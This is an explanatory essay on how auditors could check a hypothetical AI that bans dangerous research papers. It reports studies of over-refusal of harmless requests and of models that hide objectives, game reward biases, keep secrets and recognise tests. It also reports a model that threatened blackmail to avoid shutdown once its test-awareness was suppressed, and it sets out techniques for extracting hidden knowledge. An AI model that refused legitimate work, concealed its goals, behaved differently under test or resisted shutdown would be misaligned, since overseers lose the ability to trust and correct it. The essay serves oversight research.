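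The first four models in the table refused harmless requests far more often than GPT-6 Astra, which refused 4.7 per cent in SecureBio's test. Both the models and the questions differ, and a rate of wrongful refusal means little without the list of questions used. Four models from Anthropic refused about 10 per cent of the harmless requests to predict a protein's structure, 84 per cent of those to design an enzyme and all of those to make a protein more stable (although there were only three of these). Their refusals evidently depended on the type of task as well as the target.

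Auditors could use matched requests to investigate the chemist's ban. They would replace her compound with one known to be safe and leave the rest of the paper unchanged. If the AI still banned the paper, her compound probably wasn't the reason.

The *RefusalBench* figures have two limitations. Even the requests about dangerous targets described legitimate research, so a refusal wasn't always the right answer. The test also ran each of its 47 requests five times, which is less informative than running 235 different requests, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

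As a further check, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. They kept the wording secret but published a hash of each request, so an approved researcher who obtains the text can confirm it is the original. They didn't add a random string before hashing, so anyone who guessed a request's exact wording could confirm the guess.

### When the AI recognises the test

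An AI that recognises planted papers could treat them fairly and still ban others to help those it favours. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

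The models might be less likely to notice a test when nobody asks them about it. But one of the questions Li and colleagues used was whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Someone who sends a planted case always knows this, and may find it hard to hide.

A model's internal activity can also reflect the difference between a test and ordinary use when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. All six classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, though far from perfectly.

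The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but when the researchers switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes threatened to.

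Both findings could be right, because Knecht and colleagues looked at what models said about being tested, while Sonnet 4.5's suspicion was internal. Switching off the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

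Planted papers are a weaker test if the AI can recognise them. Suppose it spots 80 of the 100 and judges those perfectly. If it has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly banning each of the other 20, the auditors' chance of catching at least one wrongful ban drops from 87 to 33 per cent. To make the planted papers harder to spot, auditors could ask working chemists to submit real, harmless papers through the usual channels. Planted cases are better at catching honest mistakes than favouritism, because an honest AI that confuses two compounds will probably confuse them in a test as well.

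Auditors can also plant dangerous papers to see whether the AI lets them through, but only if they already know about the danger. An AI that correctly bans every known route to a nerve agent might still be wrong about the chemist's third step. Only the guardian AI has the relevant secret, so nobody else can write a test question about it.

### Searching for a hidden motive

Auditors could look for the motives behind the AI's decisions instead of testing the decisions themselves. The best-known trial of this approach is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to believe that the programs used to score its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so.

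Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to act in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

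This kind of audit suits claim 5, even-handedness. If a guardian AI secretly favours its builder's business partners, auditors can learn that without learning any chemistry. But giving auditors the AI's weights also gives them the secret, in a form they might be able to extract. Searching the training data would be safer if the AI had worked out the secret for itself, but the data might still contain everything it used to do so.

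*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. The behaviours ranged from flattering users to a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator replaced the human teams, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses about a model was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used another AI to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity were less effective, and one meant to push that activity towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3 per cent.

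The results also depended on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. The best tool worked nearly 87 per cent of the time on some models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also had the tougher training against confessing. The builders of a guardian AI wouldn't know which of these cases applied to their model.

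The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could count a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses matched it. Real auditors wouldn't know the answer and would need to check each guess.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Claim 2, that the hazard is real, depends on what the AI knows about the danger. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

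- One kind knew a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it but never said it.
- Another obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction was.
- The last gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in another version a man, and claimed not to know.

The researchers compared ways of helping a smaller AI, acting as the auditor, to guess the secret. The most effective were simple. In one, they wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. All the methods largely failed on the secret word at first, although asking for it in another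 language helped.

Reading the models' internal activity also helped, but less. Adding random noise to that activity or showing the models many examples of assistants giving away secrets helped little. The auditor's job was easier than it would be in real life, because it knew what sort of secret to look for. It could also get the user's gender right half the time by guessing at random, and it had five guesses at the encoded instruction.

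In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than on models trained to keep secrets for an experiment. They asked 90 questions on these subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Over ten attempts at each question, one model's answers included 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73 per cent. The model couldn't have learned those facts from the examples, so it must already have contained them. No method eliminated all the false answers.

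These results are encouraging for most auditors. But if the secret is how to build a weapon, a method that uncovers it 90 per cent of the time discloses the danger whenever it succeeds. A thief with a copy of the AI could use the same methods, so its builders would have to train it to resist them, which would also stop auditors from using them.

### Reading the words inside a model

The experiment that switched off Sonnet 4.5's suspicion used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. For each word a model can produce, it estimates which internal pattern makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It averages this estimate over a thousand texts. When researchers apply the tool to the model's activity at a given moment, they get a ranked list of words the model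 is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

The researchers applied the tool to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in its scoring. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the tool's list just as the model began to answer ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective, and an older tool found neither in the suspect model. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which words to look for, and the tool works best for ideas that fit into a single word.

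The lens also shows why auditors can't rely only on what a model writes. Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the copied sentence contained no arithmetic. Li and colleagues likewise treat how often a model writes that it is being tested as a minimum estimate of how often it notices. Auditors should take it seriously if a guardian AI writes that it is banning a paper to please a friend, but they can't conclude much if it writes no such thing.

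Using the lens on a guardian AI could reveal the danger the AI is trying to keep secret. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens displayed the protein's biological function. If an auditor used it while the AI was reading the chemist's third step, the top word on its list might name the weapon.

### What the AI believes and what the auditor would accept

A more basic problem would remain even if the secret were safe to extract. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and fool the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and the owners want to train it to tell them.

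The natural method is to ask the AI many questions whose answers the owners can check, and to reward it for right answers. The AI could learn to report what it believes, but it could also learn to predict what the owners would conclude from the evidence they can see, and say that. Both habits produce the same answers whenever the owners would be right, so the training rewards both equally. But if the thief has made the camera show the diamond still in place, an AI that predicts the owners' conclusion will say the diamond is safe, even if it believes the diamond is gone.

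Suppose auditors train a guardian AI to answer questions about hazards by rewarding it for right answers about known poisons and explosives. When they ask about the chemist's method, it might tell them what it believes, or it might give the answer they would find most convincing. They can't check which it did, because nobody else knows whether the method is dangerous.

The problem is less severe for the other claims, because auditors can test them without asking the AI what it believes. They can compare a ban with the published rule, or send the same paper under two names. But claim 2 depends on a fact that perhaps only the AI knows. The research on censored models doesn't settle whether auditors can test this claim, because the researchers had a list of true facts to compare the answers with.

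### Detecting knowledge without extracting it

Auditors could learn something useful from a test that shows only whether the AI believes its own explanation, so they may not need to know the secret.

Casademunt and colleagues found a simple version of such a test. They showed censored models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged nearly as well as an uncensored model. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which they had trained on statements about other subjects, such as the world's largest mammal. The probe did nearly as well as self-judgement on one model and somewhat worse on the other. A probe suits secret material because it can produce a single number without revealing the content.

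Auditors could restrict the Jacobian lens in a similar way. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues counted only words from a fixed list related to deception, including "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A guardian AI's auditors could choose such a list in advance, add the names of the AI builder's business partners, and have a sealed machine report the count and delete everything else. This would resemble the information barrier arms inspectors use on warheads, and both sides would again have to trust the machine.

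Even yes-or-no results would reveal the secret to anyone who could test enough papers of their own choosing. The auditors should therefore choose the papers themselves and publish only totals.

Suppose the guardian AI has issued 1,000 bans, in the same invented proportions as before: 700 justified, 200 sincere mistakes and 100 that it knows to be groundless. A detector flags 90 per cent of the bans the AI doesn't believe in and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those it does. It therefore flags 90 of the groundless bans and 45 of the others, so two-thirds of the bans it flags are groundless ones. That would be good evidence for claim 5. But the detector would fail to flag about 190 of the 200 mistaken bans, because the AI believes in those as firmly as it does in the justified ones.

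## Could a second AI inspect the secret and report only a verdict?

To find the guardian AI's sincere mistakes, somebody has to read its reasons and judge them, and any human who does so will know the secret. A second AI could do the reading instead. For the chemist's ban, it might work like this:

1. Before any ban, a legislature publishes the criteria, names the AI model that will act as reviewer, and limits it to two answers, "upheld" and "not upheld".
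2. Technicians load the model onto a sealed machine.
3. The guardian AI sends the machine its encrypted file on the ban. The chemist sends her paper herself, so a file about the wrong compound won't match it.
4. The reviewer reads both, applies the criteria and gives one of the two answers.
5. The machine erases everything else and signs a receipt showing which model it ran on which documents.

Researchers have already built or described most of the parts, mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data.

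### Reading without keeping

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until she has read it, and by then she has little reason to pay for it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tried to solve this problem with a simulated market in which AI sellers offered passages from 725 research papers. An AI buyer read each passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the program erased rejected passages from its memory. GPT-4 bought the most useful passage and no others about 17 per cent more often when it could read the text than when it saw only the titles.

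The experiment supports the idea that an AI can judge a text and then forget it, but the researchers ran the whole market themselves, so no seller had to verify that the AI had forgotten the text. The models' choices also depended partly on the order of the passages. An AI reviewer might likewise give a different verdict if it read the chemist's paper before the file, so it should judge each case in both orders.

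In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a model for private computations that cryptography can't handle. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs, and the model keeps nothing between jobs. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a company stores passwords unsafely, but the company won't show its code. The agreed model reads the code and answers only yes or no. A zero-knowledge proof would need a program that defines "unsafely", whereas the model can work from an ordinary sentence.

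The drawback is a weaker guarantee, because the verdict is only as reliable as the model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to the three-colour puzzle that some zero-knowledge proofs use. It was right 35 per cent of the time. When it accepted a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the valid ones. Newer models are much stronger, and even this one did better at writing a program to do the check.

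*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) reports no experiments, but it gives a useful list of what such a system must get right. Its simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it.

| Requirement | In the chemist's case |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The technicians can't read the guardian AI's file |
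| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the verdict to the secret |
| Input verification | The file is the one the guardian AI committed to on the day of the ban |
| Output verification | The agreed model really produced the verdict |
| Flow governance | The overseer can't change the criteria or the permitted answers alone |

Trask and colleagues also describe a "recursive oversight problem," in which anyone given access to information to watch for its misuse could misuse it too. A cleared advocate poses this problem because she remembers what she read. Erasing the AI reviewer is supposed to avoid it.

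### A working machine

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version of what Shumailov and colleagues had described. They ran small language models on Intel and Nvidia chips that hide a program's memory from whoever operates the computer. The machine hashes the model, the documents and the answer, and signs the result with a key protected by the hardware. Hashing the model takes about a minute and happens only once. After that, signing adds less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. Duddu and He report that one purely cryptographic method would need about five minutes for each word or piece of a word a model produces.

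A sealed machine doesn't stop the model from putting the secret in its answer. Duddu and He gave models texts with protected details, then asked questions designed to extract them. The undefended models revealed some of those details in 49 to 100 per cent of their answers. The rate fell to between 0 and 4 per cent after the researchers trained the models to resist and added another model to check and rewrite the answers.

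A 4 per cent leak rate might be acceptable for names in a document, but it would be disastrous for weapon designs. But those models, unlike the chemist's reviewer, could write free text. Even a model's response time can reveal something, since longer answers take longer to write, so Duddu and He made every answer take as long as the longest one allowed.

### A budget of questions

A yes-or-no verdict can reveal at most one bit of information about the secret. A choice among 1,024 prepared sentences could reveal ten bits, and a 200-word explanation could reveal the whole secret.

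Even a one-bit answer can reveal too much if the question itself describes the danger, as it would with Szilard's household bomb. People therefore have to check that each question is safe to answer and also limit the number of answers.

Verdicts that are harmless individually can also reveal the secret together, since ten yes-or-no answers can identify one option among 1,024. If a secret is equally likely to be any of *N* possibilities, a questioner's chance of guessing it after *k* yes-or-no verdicts is at most 2ᵏ ÷ *N*. This bound suggests a way to limit the number of questions, though none of these papers proposes such a limit.

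Suppose there are 1,048,576 ways to carry out the chemist's kind of purification, and one of them is dangerous.

| Verdicts given | Fewest possibilities the questioner can count on having left | Chance of guessing the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million |
| 5 | 32,768 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 32 | about 3% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

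If the legislature wants to keep that chance below 1 in 1,000, it can allow only ten verdicts about the secret. The chemist and other researchers could pool their answers, so they must all share those ten.

She should therefore get one question, fixed before the ban: "Does this ban meet all the published criteria?" If the answer is no, the ban ends, and she doesn't need to know which criterion it failed. She shouldn't be able to ask about each step of her method separately, because with a seven-step method, at most seven verdicts would point to the dangerous step. Resubmitting the paper without its third step would have to count as a question too, because she would learn something from whether the guardian AI banned it again.

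Because the reviewer forgets everything, somebody else must count its verdicts without knowing which bans protect the same secret. The guardian AI could label related files, but the labels would show them which methods have something dangerous in common. Counting all chemistry bans together would be safer, but would reach the limit on verdicts sooner. A self-serving overseer could even use up the limit deliberately by sending trivial bans for review, so auditors should choose the cases.

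Once the budget is used up, the reviewer could publish only totals. Forty separate verdicts can carry 40 bits, but a total such as "31 of 40 upheld" has 41 possible values, so it carries at most about 5.4 bits. The public would learn how often the guardian AI was wrong, but the chemist wouldn't learn whether it was wrong about her.

### Letting two AIs argue

A guardian AI may be much more capable than the model reviewing it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for a weaker judge to decide between stronger AIs. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and point out each other's errors, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

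*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is especially relevant because the judge in its experiment couldn't see the text under debate. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds over two possible answers to a question about it. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

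| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is a reason not to let a guardian AI present its case unopposed. The 2026 paper *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many human errors in earlier single-adviser experiments to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

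Later results are less encouraging, especially for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about little-known science and technology, with no hidden text. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a real gain but still not far above guessing. In one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, which might have been chance. In most settings the AI judges gained little.

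The capability gap between overseer and AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training AIs to debate reduced how much they exploited flaws in their reward, but warns that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless restricted.

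### The passage that wins the debate

Khan and colleagues also tried debates without quotations, and the AI judge became less accurate. It did best when the debaters could use quotations but not arguments. Khan's team points out that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) similarly found that human judges tended to do better when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, though the samples were small.

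This is a serious obstacle for the chemist. An AI defending her ban would win by quoting the line in the file that explains how her third step removes the impurity, which would reveal the secret to a human judge.

Theorists have found ways for a judge to inspect less of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how few bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that very few can be enough, even for complex problems. In the version studied in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a cross-examiner stops the debate at a claim it disputes, and the judge settles only that claim. But if the two AIs disagree about the third step, the judge will have to examine the dangerous claim.

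The debate could instead take place inside the sealed machine, before an AI judge whose memory the machine then erases. That protects the secret but gives up human judges, who benefited more reliably than AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Verified quotations would also prove less than in Khan's experiment, where the story determined the right answer. A quotation from the guardian AI's file shows only that the guardian wrote it, and the file may be wrong.

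### Can people trust the reviewer?

The reviewer might make the same mistakes as the guardian AI, since developers train their models on much the same material. More reviewers may not help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61 per cent, only slightly more than the best single judge's 89.55, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much less a verdict reveals when the reviewer shares the guardian AI's mistakes. Take the invented 1,000 bans again, of which 700 are justified, 200 are sincere mistakes and 100 are knowingly groundless. Suppose the reviewer upholds 95 per cent of the justified bans and 20 per cent of the groundless ones. If its errors are independent of the guardian AI's, it might also uphold 20 per cent of the mistaken bans. An upheld ban would then have a 92 per cent chance of being justified, compared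 with 70 per cent before the review. If the reviewer instead shares three-quarters of the guardian AI's mistakes and upholds 20 per cent of the rest, the chance is only 79 per cent. Even then, the verdict tells the chemist more than the overseer's unexplained order did.

The reviewer might also be too weak to follow the file, or the guardian AI might write a file that misleads it. But people can test the reviewer far more freely than a guardian AI, because the reviewer doesn't know the secret until it reads the file. Auditors could give it 300 files with deliberate errors, such as a swapped compound or a false calculation. If it rejected all 300, it would probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of errors of that kind. The auditors would learn less about how well it catches subtle errors in chemistry that no human understands.

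The machine's receipt can show that the agreed model read the agreed documents, if people trust Intel and Nvidia. Duddu and He do not cover attacks that infer a secret from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Full checking works best with a model whose weights are public, but the guardian AI could then test files on a copy until one fooled it. To make that harder, the guardian AI could commit to its file before a public lottery chooses one of several approved reviewers.

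It is harder to prove that the file was erased than to prove which model ran, because a receipt for the answer doesn't show that every copy of the file is gone. Shumailov and colleagues noted that some leading Nvidia chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing stayed in memory, so operators had to isolate them and cut the power. The researchers imagine a chip designed so that it can't store what it reads. Inspectors could X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. For the most serious secrets, they could also watch someone destroy the machine.

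The two AIs might also coordinate against the people relying on them, so those people should choose a reviewer from a different developer and allow no contact between the AIs beyond the file.

### What a verdict could settle

| Claim | What the reviewer could check | What people would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the facts in the file fall under the rule | That those facts are true |
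| Hazard | Whether the file concerns her method and its argument holds together | That both AIs haven't misunderstood the danger |
| Fit | Whether any milder option on a published list would work | That the list includes the good options |
| Need for secrecy | Whether published papers already give the reason away | That specialists don't know it from unpublished work |
| Even-handedness | Whether similar files led to similar decisions | That the guardian AI handed over all its files |

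An AI reviewer's biggest advantage over a cryptographic proof is in checking whether secrecy is needed, because it can recognise the same idea in different words. Its search would also need protection, since anyone who saw which papers it opened could guess what it was looking for. Duddu and He's system therefore reads every document in the collection in the same order each time. In their test, this cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant document from 63 to 5 per cent. They think the method would be too slow for more than about 100,000 documents, so it couldn't yet search the whole chemical literature.

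The second AI could judge fairly well whether the guardian AI had the authority to impose the restriction and applied it even-handedly, if the guardian AI's files are complete. People can partly check that against independent logs. A verdict of "upheld" on the hazard would mean that the second AI found the guardian AI's argument convincing. People could choose the second AI and test it on dangers they already understand, but they would have to trust its judgement about the secret one.
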